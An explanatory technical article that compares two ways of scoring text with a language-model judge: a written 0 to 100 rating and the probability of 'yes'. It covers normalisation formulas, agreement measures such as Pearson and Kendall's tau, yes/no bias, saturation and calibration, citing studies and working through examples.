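# Scoring text with a language model: the probability of "yes" compared with a written 0 to 100 rating

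## Two ways to get a score out of a language model

Developers and researchers use large language models to rate summaries, translations, stories and chatbot replies, largely because human raters are slow and expensive. A model in this role is called a *judge*. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the term broadly, as a model that takes one or more samples with some context and can output a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. There are two common ways to get a score. Developers can ask the judge to write a number, such as 85 out of 100, or they can ask it a yes-or-no question about the text and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score.

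Suppose a program has continued the opening line "Maya had saved for months to buy a telescope" as follows:

> She carried it up to the roof on the first clear night. She could not find the moon, so she knocked on her neighbour's door. He showed her how to turn the lens. Maya saw the moon and went home happy.

The story mostly makes sense, although Maya goes home without having left the building. One prompt gives the judge the opening and the storyline, followed by a request for a score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and ends with "Score:". The other gives it the same text, followed by the question "Is the storyline well written?", and ends with "Answer:". Both are simplified from prompts in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

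The judge might reply "85" to the first prompt, which is a *verbal rating*. For the second prompt, the score is the probability the judge assigns to the reply "Yes", say 0.83, so nobody has to read the reply itself. We call this score a *yes-probability*. Both prompts use *pointwise scoring*, in which the judge sees each text alone. A pairwise prompt would show it two storylines and ask which is better.

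### From prompt to probabilities

Language models read and write text in *tokens*. A token is a word, a part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a short run of digits. In English most tokens correspond to words, but this is less true in other languages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

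Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. These probabilities add up to 1, and together they form the *next-token distribution*. The computation has two stages. The network first produces a raw score for each token, its logit, which can be any real number. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If u(t) is the logit of token t, its probability is

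p(t) = exp(u(t)) / Σ exp(u(s)),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

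Programming interfaces usually return a token's *log-probability*, the natural logarithm of its probability. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and the further below 0 it falls, the less likely the token. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model had to assign a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra to one of four categories. The token "Art" had a log-probability of −0.028, which gives a probability of 97.23% when exponentiated. "Sports" had −4.278, or 1.39%. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-probabilities add. An interface returns only the few most likely tokens at each position, and Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* gives a limit of 20.

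Producing text requires picking one token from the distribution, a step called *decoding*. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same model with the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In the toy example, "all" would come up in 44% of draws and "that" in 8%. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are by dividing every logit by a constant before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. After each choice, the model adds the new token to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position.

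### What the written answer leaves out

Decoding keeps one token and drops the rest of the distribution. This may matter a good deal for a grade, though it hardly matters for an essay or a recipe, where the reader wants the text. For example, a judge might rate two storylines, using a single token for each rating. For the first storyline it gives probability 0.40 to "85", 0.35 to "75" and 0.25 to "70". For the second it gives 0.40 to "85", 0.35 to "90" and 0.25 to "95". Greedy decoding prints 85 for both, although all the other ratings in the first distribution are below 85 and all the others in the second are above it. *TrustJudge* (2025) states formally that the function from a distribution to its most likely score is not one-to-one, so different distributions can produce the same score.

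Sampling does not fix this, because a single draw for the first storyline might be 85 today and 70 tomorrow, and only many draws would reveal the shape of the distribution. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how much such ratings vary by having twelve judge models rate the same responses ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. For the most consistent models, 70 to 80% of individual ratings matched the response's most frequent rating, compared with 40 to 50% for the least consistent.

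A written answer to the yes-or-no question loses even more information than a written rating. Storylines with yes-probabilities of 0.55 and 0.97 both get a "Yes" under greedy decoding. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) calls a sampled verdict of this kind a "one-bit degradation" of the probability it came from. A written number from 0 to 100 can preserve some gradation because it has 101 possible values, or at most about 6.7 bits. Getting a graded score from the yes-or-no question requires reading the probability directly instead of decoding an answer.

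Probabilities can also be used with a rating scale. Averaging all the ratings, each weighted by its probability, gives the *expected rating*, a method halfway between the other two. It would separate the two storylines above, at about 78 and 89. The average still does not show how widely the ratings were spread. For this reason, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge's score distribution holds information about uncertainty and disagreement that any single number loses. A question with only two possible answers avoids this problem, because the probability of "yes" also determines the probability of "no".

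The discarded part may not be useful. A probability with six decimal places is a finer score than a whole number, but the extra digits could be noise unrelated to the storyline's quality. Only testing can show whether they carry information about quality, and the answer depends partly on what the score is for.

### What people use the scores for

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sorts the uses of judges into evaluating models, improving them and constructing data. The most familiar use is comparing systems. Each system answers the same prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the system with the higher average wins. In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers to one prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Judges also filter training data and supply rewards, the numbers that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase.

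These uses require different properties of a score. Best-of-n selection depends only on the relative order of the answers to one prompt, not on whether the scores are right in absolute terms, as Landesberg (2026) observes in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. If the judge gave every answer 30 points too few, or squared every score, the same answer would still win. Order is also enough when a company can afford to have people check a fixed number of answers and sends them the lowest-scoring ones. Gulati and Wunder point out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores selects the same answers for review.

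A filter with a fixed cut-off depends on the values of the scores as well as their order. *DKL* (2026), a study of how to teach models the content of books, used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and discarded every pair below 10. One book's set shrank from 425 pairs to 313 and another's from 2,269 to 1,554. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that human checkers had found to be badly formed. If a slightly stricter judge had put the pairs in the same order but never given more than a 9, the filter would have deleted both sets. Keeping the best 70% of pairs would avoid this problem, but it would also keep 70% of a bad dataset.

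When scores are used as training rewards, the gaps between them can matter as well as their order. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding ten points to every score therefore changes nothing, but stretching the gaps at the top of the scale changes the training even if the order stays the same. A system's average score also depends on the gaps, because one very good answer can make up for several slightly worse ones, and the spacing of the scale determines how many.

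### Measuring agreement with human scores

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its scores with human scores for the same texts. Four measures recur in the experiments, and the best judge by one measure may not be the best by another. The table applies the four measures to invented scores from three judges for four storylines, A to D.

| | A | B | C | D | Pearson | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy | Tau-b |
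|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | | |
| Judge 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 90 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Judge 3 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Judge 1 has the order exactly right, but its jump from 12 to 90 is not linear and lowers the correlation to 0.79. Extreme values can also raise the correlation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of automatic scores for translations, added a single distant point to a noisy example and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

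*Spearman correlation* is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. It replaces the scores 10, 11, 12 and 90 with 1, 2, 3 and 4, so Judge 1 has a perfect correlation of 1.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do. Four storylines make six pairs. Judge 2 reverses B and C and gets the other five right, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. Judge 3 gives B and C the same score, a *tie*. The table counts a tie as half a point, following *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025).

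*Kendall's tau* also works on pairs. It takes the number of pairs in the right order (C), subtracts the number in the wrong order (D), and divides by the number of all pairs. Without ties it is the same information on a different scale, since tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, as the derivation in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows. *Tau-b* is the version that adjusts for ties:

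tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + J)).

Here H counts the pairs tied only in the human scores, and J counts the pairs tied only in the judge's. For Judge 3, C is 5, D and H are 0 and J is 1, so tau-b is 5/√30, or 0.91. The adjustment gives a judge no credit for a tie that is also in the human scores. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six texts whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A metric that reproduces the four-way tie and swaps only the last two texts has a tau-b of 0.78. Another metric gives different scores to the four tied texts, which makes six of the fifteen pairs wrong, and still has a tau-b of 0.77.

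None of these measures shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that scores every storyline 30 points too high can get a perfect result on all four and still be useless with a fixed cut-off.

The result also depends on which texts are analysed together. Landesberg had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with reference scores. The Pearson correlation across all the answers was 0.47. Much of that came from agreement about which prompts tend to get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. After he subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Picking the answer GPT-5 rated highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have given.

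## How the probability of "yes" becomes a score

The probability of "yes" comes from a single next-token distribution. The judge model processes the prompt once, and a program looks up the probabilities of a few tokens at the position where the verdict should appear. The calculation is simple, but several choices in it can change the score.

### From question to score

The prompt must ask a yes-or-no question, with "yes" meaning that the text is good. The full storyline question from Chen and colleagues is whether the text is "well-written and consistent with the beginning of the story". The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be "yes" or "no".

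Chat models are less predictable because they may open with a phrase such as "Based on the storyline". Developers who control the start of the reply can use *prefilling*, which means writing the first words for the model, such as "My answer is:", and then reading the probabilities for the next token. If the reply has to follow a fixed data format, the verdict comes later and the program must find the token that begins it, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) does in a study of judges with four possible verdicts.

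Next, the program collects the tokens that mean "yes" or "no". "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and so are the same words with a space in front, which makes four forms of each word. For the story about Maya's telescope, a judge might give them these probabilities:

| Form of the word | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letter, space in front | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Capital letter, no space | 0.15 | 0.03 |
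| Lower case, space in front | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Lower case, no space | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Sum | 0.78 | 0.16 |

The remaining 0.06 is on other tokens, such as "The" or "It". The two sums are p(yes) and p(no), and the last step turns them into one number. The *normalised* form divides p(yes) by the total for both answers:

score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

Maya's story scores 0.78/0.94, or 0.83. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, as do Gulati and Wunder. Girrbach and colleagues use p(yes) without dividing, which would give the story 0.78.

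Chen and colleagues had to work with an interface that returned only the five most likely tokens, so some forms of "yes" or "no" could be missing. They used

score = max(p(yes), 1 − p(no)),

where each sum covers only the forms among those five. If no other token has more than 0.03, the five for Maya's story are three forms of "yes" and the two capitalised forms of "no". That makes p(no) 0.14 and the score 0.86.

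This second formula always gives 1 − p(no), because both sums come from the same distribution and cannot add up to more than 1, so 1 − p(no) is never smaller than p(yes). If no form of "no" is among the five tokens, p(no) counts as 0 and the story gets a score of 1, whether p(yes) is 0.95 or 0.55. It would also get 1 if neither word were on the list. Gulati and Wunder avoid this by normalising over whatever verdict tokens the interface returns, and by giving a neutral 0.5 if it returns none. When they set the list's limit at 20 tokens or more, they needed the 0.5 for at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any of their six tests.

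### How the formulas can disagree

The normalised form and the top-five form can rank the same two texts differently:

| | p(yes) | p(no) | Other tokens | p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) | max(p(yes), 1 − p(no)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.857 | 0.90 |
| Text B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.870 | 0.88 |

The cause is r, the probability on tokens that are neither "yes" nor "no". Since p(yes), p(no) and r add up to 1, the top-five form equals p(yes) + r, so it counts every other token as a "yes". This raises the score of text A, where r is 0.30. The normalised form divides r between the two answers in proportion to the probability each already has. For text A, six sevenths of 0.30, or 0.257, goes to "yes", which brings the score from 0.60 to 0.857. Using p(yes) alone gives none of r to "yes".

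The best treatment depends on how the judge would have continued. A reply whose first token is "It" could become "It is a lovely story" or "It makes no sense". The three scores never differ by more than r, so the choice hardly matters when r is small, and it makes sense to check r before choosing a formula.

The normalised score can also be written in terms of the ratio between the two sums. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(yes) gives

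score = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), where L = log(p(yes) / p(no)).

The *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, turns L into the score. L is the *log-odds* of the score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the score to 1 minus the score. In the example, this ratio is 6 for text A and 6.67 for text B, so L is 1.79 for A and 1.90 for B. The sigmoid always rises as L rises, so the score ranks texts in the same order as L. The top-five form can reverse that order because it depends on r as well as L.

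If the program reads one token for each answer, L is the difference between the two logits, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator and it cancels in the ratio. Log-odds are also easier to tell apart than probabilities when many scores are very close to 0 or 1.

### Where the method came from

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) used an early version of this method to test whether models could recognise their own correct answers to factual questions. A model first answered a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. It then received the question again with its proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability of (A), which the paper calls P(True). Open answers would split the probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and the fixed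 options avoid this.

With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, meaning it did not match how often the answers were right. Calibration improved with 20 worked examples in the prompt. For the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers overall.

Zhong and colleagues applied a similar idea to text quality later in 2022. Their evaluator, UniEval, is a version of the language model T5 that they trained to answer questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" They had no large set of human scores, so they used existing reference summaries as good examples and damaged them to make bad ones. They made summaries incoherent by replacing a sentence with one from a similar summary, and less fluent by repeating, deleting or shuffling some words. They used 30,000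 examples for each quality, half of them good. Chen and colleagues later put their question to general-purpose models without training them for the task.

### Scoring the text's own probability

GPTScore and BARTScore also turn token probabilities into a measure of quality, but they use the tokens of the text under evaluation and never ask for a verdict. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, define their score as

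GPTScore = Σ w(t) · log p(h(t) | prompt, h(1), …, h(t−1)),

where h(t) is the text's token at position t and w(t) is its weight, which they set equal for all tokens. To evaluate the fluency of a summary, the prompt tells the model to generate a fluent and grammatical summary of the source. The score measures how likely the model would have been to write this particular summary in reply. BARTScore, an earlier method, averages over the tokens instead.

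The results are on a different scale from a yes-probability. BARTScore runs from minus infinity to 0, and Zhong and colleagues give an example summary that scores −5.19. When every token has a weight of 1, GPTScore also depends heavily on length. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token summary scores −13.9 and a 40-token summary scores −27.7, although the average log-probability per token is −0.69 for both.

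A more basic difference is that these methods give higher scores to text the model would expect. Fu and colleagues assume that a model assigns higher probability to better text. This is often reasonable, but a cliché is easier to predict than an original image, so the duller of two good stories can get the higher likelihood score. A yes-or-no question at least asks the judge about the quality being measured.

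On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores for four qualities, UniEval had an average Spearman correlation of 0.474 with the human scores, compared with 0.385 for BARTScore. UniEval also had special training, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the formula. Its correlation fell to 0.422 when Zhong and colleagues left out a preliminary stage of training on related yes-or-no tasks.

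### Missing tokens and missing answers

An incomplete list of verdict tokens may do no harm. For Maya's story, counting only the capitalised forms gives 0.70/0.84, which is still 0.83. The omission matters when the probability is split between capitalised and other forms differently for "yes" than for "no". If the judge puts 0.40 on "Yes", 0.40 on "yes" and 0.20 on "No", the full list gives 0.80 but the capitalised forms alone give 0.67.

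A list can also be too broad. Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3, including "not" and "November", that match "no" if a program checks only how a token begins. But in their tests, where three judge models evaluated answers to maths problems, switching to exact matching made little difference. It changed the chance that a correct answer scored above an incorrect one by at most about 0.001, presumably because "November" is an unlikely reply to a yes-or-no question.

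The problem is more serious when the judge was unlikely to start its reply with "yes" or "no". Suppose p(yes) is 0.004 and p(no) is 0.001, and nearly all the remaining probability is on "Let", as in "Let me go through the story". The normalised score is 0.80, the same as for a judge with 0.80 on "yes" and 0.20 on "no".

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often this happens when a judge chooses between two responses. They told five small open models to answer with exactly one character and checked whether the most likely first token was one of the two permitted labels. On a set of difficult technical questions, three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models failed this check for 12% to 49% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini failed it for under 3%.

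The rate also depended on the prompt and the task. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs that passed from 51% to 68%. The same model passed every time on a set of short instruction-following tasks. In a separate multiple-choice test that Villuri and colleagues cite, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid first token only 9.5% of the time. A good result with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a good result with another.

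For the 924 pairs that failed the check, the researchers compared the two labels' probabilities anyway. When they swapped the order of the responses, the preferred label stayed in the same position in 89.7% of pairs, nearly always the first. This happened in 47.5% of pairs when they let the judge write out its answer. But overall accuracy barely changed in most conditions, because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs with either method.

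These results come from prompts that compare two responses. A yes-or-no question about one text has no second response to swap, but the basic problem still applies because both methods compare two probabilities that may be tiny. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often the first token is a verdict, which can be measured without human labels. They also propose using the first token when it is a verdict and generating a full reply only when it isn't. In their tests, this cut the number of generated replies by 85.5%.

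Even when the first token is a valid label, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. Similarly, a yes-or-no judge could begin with "No major problems" and then approve the story. Villuri and colleagues found that up to 5.5% of replies opened with one label and ended with the other.

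Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling as a remedy on eight models and 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. They began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. A plain instruction in the prompt had already raised that score to 70.2%, so getting any valid answer accounted for much of the improvement. Prefilling occasionally lowered accuracy, as it did for an older Gemma model, which fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test about moral choices.

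The method may not work for some judges. Girrbach and colleagues found that Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to write ratings, did not follow the yes-or-no prompt, and its probabilities of "yes" were useless as scores.

### A pull towards "yes" or "no"

A judge may answer as instructed and still favour one answer. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

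This matters less for a yes-probability if the pull is the same for every text, because it then adds a constant to the log-odds, which changes the scores but not the ranking. For example, a constant of 2 moves a text's log-odds from −1 to +1, which raises its score from 0.27 to 0.73 and takes it past a cut-off of 0.5. The judges in the Python study wrote out their verdicts, so the results do not show whether their probabilities would have ranked the feedback well.

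A higher cut-off may help in this situation. Jain and colleagues did something comparable with votes from 14 judges. They rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, which caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under majority voting. They still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Choosing such a threshold requires some texts with human labels.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It also cites 2025 work by Braun, in which models tended to answer "No" to English questions about legal texts.

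The lean can have several sources. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them by asking ten models about moral dilemmas. The study asked both whether the models approved of an action and whether they opposed it, changed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of −0.70, towards the word "no", and a smaller one towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", but with A and B it had a pull of +0.42 towards whichever label affirmed the proposition. Neutral labels would therefore remove most of Claude's bias but expose GPT-5.6-Luna's. It is unknown whether these pulls are as large for questions about writing.

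One way to correct for a judge's pull towards "yes" is to ask the question both ways. Suppose the judge's log-odds of "yes" are q + b for "Is the storyline well written?" and −q + b for "Is the storyline badly written?", where q reflects the story and b is the pull towards "yes". Subtracting the second from the first and halving the result gives q. This works only if b is the same for both questions and the judge treats "badly written" as the exact opposite of "well written". The second condition is doubtful for a mediocre story.

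With neutral labels, the judge may also be biased toward the letter A. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) randomly assigns A and B to "true" and "false" for each question. This prevents a consistent bias across a dataset, but it could add noise to a ranking, since two equally good texts may get different assignments. Asking about each text with both assignments and averaging the results would avoid this but double the number of queries.

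### One question per quality

Whether a storyline is well written and consistent with its opening is a question about two qualities. Maya's story is readable and, apart from the slip about going home, follows from her buying the telescope. A score of 0.5 could result from a low assessment of the prose, from the slip, or from uncertainty about how to weigh one against the other. The score for a broader question, such as "Is this story good?", could have even more explanations.

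UniEval uses a separate question for each quality. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a poor summary of an article about the footballer Harry Kane. The summary's three sentences have little to do with one another. UniEval gave it 0.92 for fluency, 0.41 for factual consistency, 0.28 for relevance and 0.04 for coherence. On the same scale, human experts gave it 1.00, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.00. The average of UniEval's scores is 0.41, which doesn't show that the summary is fluent but incoherent.

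Further tests suggest that some of these qualities are distinct. A version of UniEval trained only on consistency had a Spearman correlation of 0.472 with human scores for consistency, but only 0.176 for coherence. For coherence, a version trained on coherence reached 0.546 and one trained on relevance reached 0.543. These last two results may be close partly because the researchers made the incoherent and irrelevant training summaries in nearly the same way, by swapping in sentences from elsewhere.

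Asking a separate question about each quality also makes it easier to add a new one. Zhong and colleagues asked UniEval, without training it further, whether replies in a dialogue were understandable. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with human scores, compared with 0.327 for the best variant of an earlier evaluator. Each added question requires one more judge call per text.

To rate a summary's fluency and consistency, UniEval scores each sentence and averages the scores. To rate how engaging a dialogue reply is, it adds up the sentence scores, so a reply can score higher simply because it has more sentences.

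Transforming scores before combining them can also change which text ranks higher. Suppose text C gets 0.99 for fluency and 0.50 for coherence, while text D gets 0.80 and 0.75. D has the higher average probability, 0.775 to 0.745. If the developer averages the log-odds instead, C has the higher average, 2.30 to 1.24, because the step from 0.80 to 0.99 is much larger on that scale. The ranking on each individual question is the same on both scales. A developer who wants one serious weakness to count heavily could use each text's lowest score, which puts D first on either scale.

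## What the probability of "yes" measures and where it saturates

The probability of "yes" is the probability that the judge's next token will be "yes". A value of 0.9 for a story does not by itself show that the story is 90% good, that the judge is 90% sure it meets some standard, or that 90% of human raters would say "yes". A comparison with human judgements is needed to show whether the number also reflects the story's quality or readers' opinions of it.

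### Three readings of 0.9

The most ambitious reading of a yes-probability of 0.9 is "90% good", which requires a scale of quality on which the step from 0.5 to 0.6 is as large as the step from 0.9 to 1. A developer could test this reading by having people rate stories from 0 to 100 and checking whether those with a yes-probability of 0.9 average about 90. There is little reason to expect that they will, because the judge is not asked how good the story is. It should answer "yes" with near certainty to a plainly acceptable but dull story that might deserve a rating of 65.

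A developer can test whether a score of 0.9 means "90% sure" by having people decide whether each story passes, then checking whether about 90% of the stories with scores near 0.9 did. The people and the judge need to apply the same standard, however. "Well written" could mean free of mistakes or good enough to publish, and a judge that applies the lower standard will look overconfident even if it judges every story correctly by that standard.

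The probability of "yes" can be read as the share of raters who would approve of a story or as confidence that the story passes. If 60% of all readers would approve of a story, a perfectly informed judge should give it 0.6 under the first reading, but almost 1 under the second if passing means winning a majority. Measuring the share of raters who approve requires several votes on each story.

### Why confidence can rise with quality

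Even if a yes-probability measures only confidence that a story passes, it can still rank stories by quality. Suppose a story has quality q, the bar is b, and the judge's impression of the story is q plus some random error. The judge answers "yes" when its impression is above the bar. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a spread of s, then

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − b)/s)),

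and the log-odds are simply (q − b)/s.

With a bar of 50 and a spread of 5, stories of quality 65, 80 and 95 have log-odds of 3, 6 and 9. All three pass, but the better the story, the less likely it is that an error would be large enough to change the answer. Similarly, a doctor can be surer that a patient has a fever at 40°C than at 38°C, even though the question is only whether the patient has one.

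This depends on the spread being similar for every text. If the judge finds an experimental story hard to assess, s might be 20 instead of 5. A story of quality 80 would then have log-odds of 1.5 and a yes-probability of 0.82, ranking below a conventional story of quality 65, which gets 0.95 with s at 5. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous for the same reason, since the judge could understand the story well and find it borderline, or could hardly be able to assess it at all.

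### Saturation

The sigmoid squeezes large log-odds into a very small range of probabilities. The table uses the bar of 50 and spread of 5 from above.

| Quality | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" | Log-probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 65 | 3 | 0.953 | −0.049 |
| 80 | 6 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 |
| 95 | 9 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 |

Each story is 15 points better than the one before, but the probability rises by 0.453, then 0.045, then 0.0024. The rises shrink because the slope of the sigmoid at probability p is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0025 at p = 0.9975. As a result, probabilities bunch together near 0 or 1, which is called *saturation*.

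The probabilities put the stories in the same order as their quality, so Spearman correlation, pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau are all perfect here. Pearson correlation depends on the spacing, and between quality and probability it is 0.82 because the first story's probability is far from the other three, which are nearly equal. With log-odds instead of probabilities, the Pearson correlation is 1.

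Log-odds are not always better than probabilities. If human raters gave these stories 2, 5, 5 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, the human scores would saturate too, and their Pearson correlation would be above 0.99 with the probabilities and 0.77 with the log-odds. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so one text with an extreme value can dominate an average.

It is best to calculate log-odds directly from the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" rather than from rounded probabilities. Log-odds of 10 and 12 both give a probability of 1.0000 to four decimal places, and no later calculation can separate them. The log-probability of "yes" alone isn't enough because it spreads out low scores but not high ones, which are almost as bunched in the last column of the table as the probabilities are. At the top of the scale, the useful information is in the probability of "no", but "no" may be too unlikely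 to appear among the tokens that an interface returns.

Girrbach and colleagues plotted the yes-probabilities from several judges and found heavy saturation, with most scores close to either 0 or 1. They attribute the scores' lower Pearson correlations with reference ratings to this saturation, although the same scores did well at picking the better of two responses. They also point out that developers can scale and shift the scores without changing their order. But scaling and shifting don't change the Pearson correlation either, so fixing the spacing requires a nonlinear transformation such as log-odds.

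In Gulati and Wunder's tests on maths answers, 68% to 96% of yes-probabilities were saturated, meaning within 0.02 of 0 or 1. The share was highest for Gemma 3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where 1,270 of 1,319 scores were saturated. Those 1,319 answers had only 144 different scores, and the largest tie contained 64 answers.

The small differences within the bands were still useful. *AUROC* is the chance that a correct answer scores above an incorrect one, counting ties as half, and random scores would get 0.5. Gemma's yes-probabilities got 0.848, while its plain yes-or-no verdicts got 0.703. For Qwen2.5 on the same problems, the figures were 0.873 and 0.582.

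### A saturated reward for robots

A comparison in robotics suggests that saturation can sometimes damage the ranking as well. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) show a model the first part of a video of a robot attempting a task, state that the robot completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is the log-probability of "True", which should rise as the model sees more of a successful attempt.

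*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with an expected rating on a 20-level scale, using 500 robot videos. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the order of the moments in each video was 0.966 for the expected rating and 0.565 for the probability of "True". The probability of "True" tended to reach 1.0 almost immediately, so it could not distinguish later progress.

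The two methods differed in more than the formula. The expected rating averaged five evaluations, which reduces noise, and a graded scale prompts the model to consider partial progress. Saturation also cannot change a ranking by itself, because the sigmoid preserves order. Either rounding must have turned the scores into exact ties, or the log-odds must have stopped rising once the model judged the task complete. Using log-odds would fix the first problem, but the developer would need to ask a different question to fix the second.

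The low figure is not typical of the method either. On their own benchmark of robot tasks, Chen, Harrison and colleagues measured correlations of 0.942 and 0.864 with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The smaller model's correlation was only 0.316 under a rival method, which has the model write progress values for shuffled frames. On another collection of videos, the correlation was 0.874 for the smaller Qwen model but 0.430 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that Gemini's compulsory chat format lowered its correlation, since adding such a format also reduced performance in their other tests.

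The scores were often far from saturated. For successful videos with the correct instruction, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68, equivalent to a probability of 0.19. With an instruction from another task, it fell to −5.04, or 0.006. This drop is reassuring because correlation with time is a weak test on its own, which a score that tracked only elapsed time would pass perfectly.

The researchers switched to log-odds to detect whether a whole attempt had succeeded. They combined the rise in log p(True) − log p(False) over the video with log p(Yes) − log p(No) for the full video. With the larger Qwen model, this combined score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.965.

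### Calibration

Saturated probabilities are a problem for anyone who wants to read 0.99 as a 99% chance of passing. The usual measure of this is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort scores into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its texts that passed:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/n) × |average score(b) − share passed(b)|,

where n(b) is the number of texts in bin b and n is the total. A bin with an average score of 0.9 in which 70% of the texts passed has a gap of 0.2.

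Good calibration does not imply good ranking. If 60% of stories pass, a judge that gives every story 0.6 has a calibration error of zero but cannot rank them.

Instead of reading the token probability, one can ask the model to write its own estimate of how likely "yes" is. Landesberg compared these approaches on 490 pairs of answers. In one condition, the judge model chose A or B, and Landesberg read the probabilities of those tokens. In the other, the model wrote the probability that A was better. The average gap across five bins was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones.

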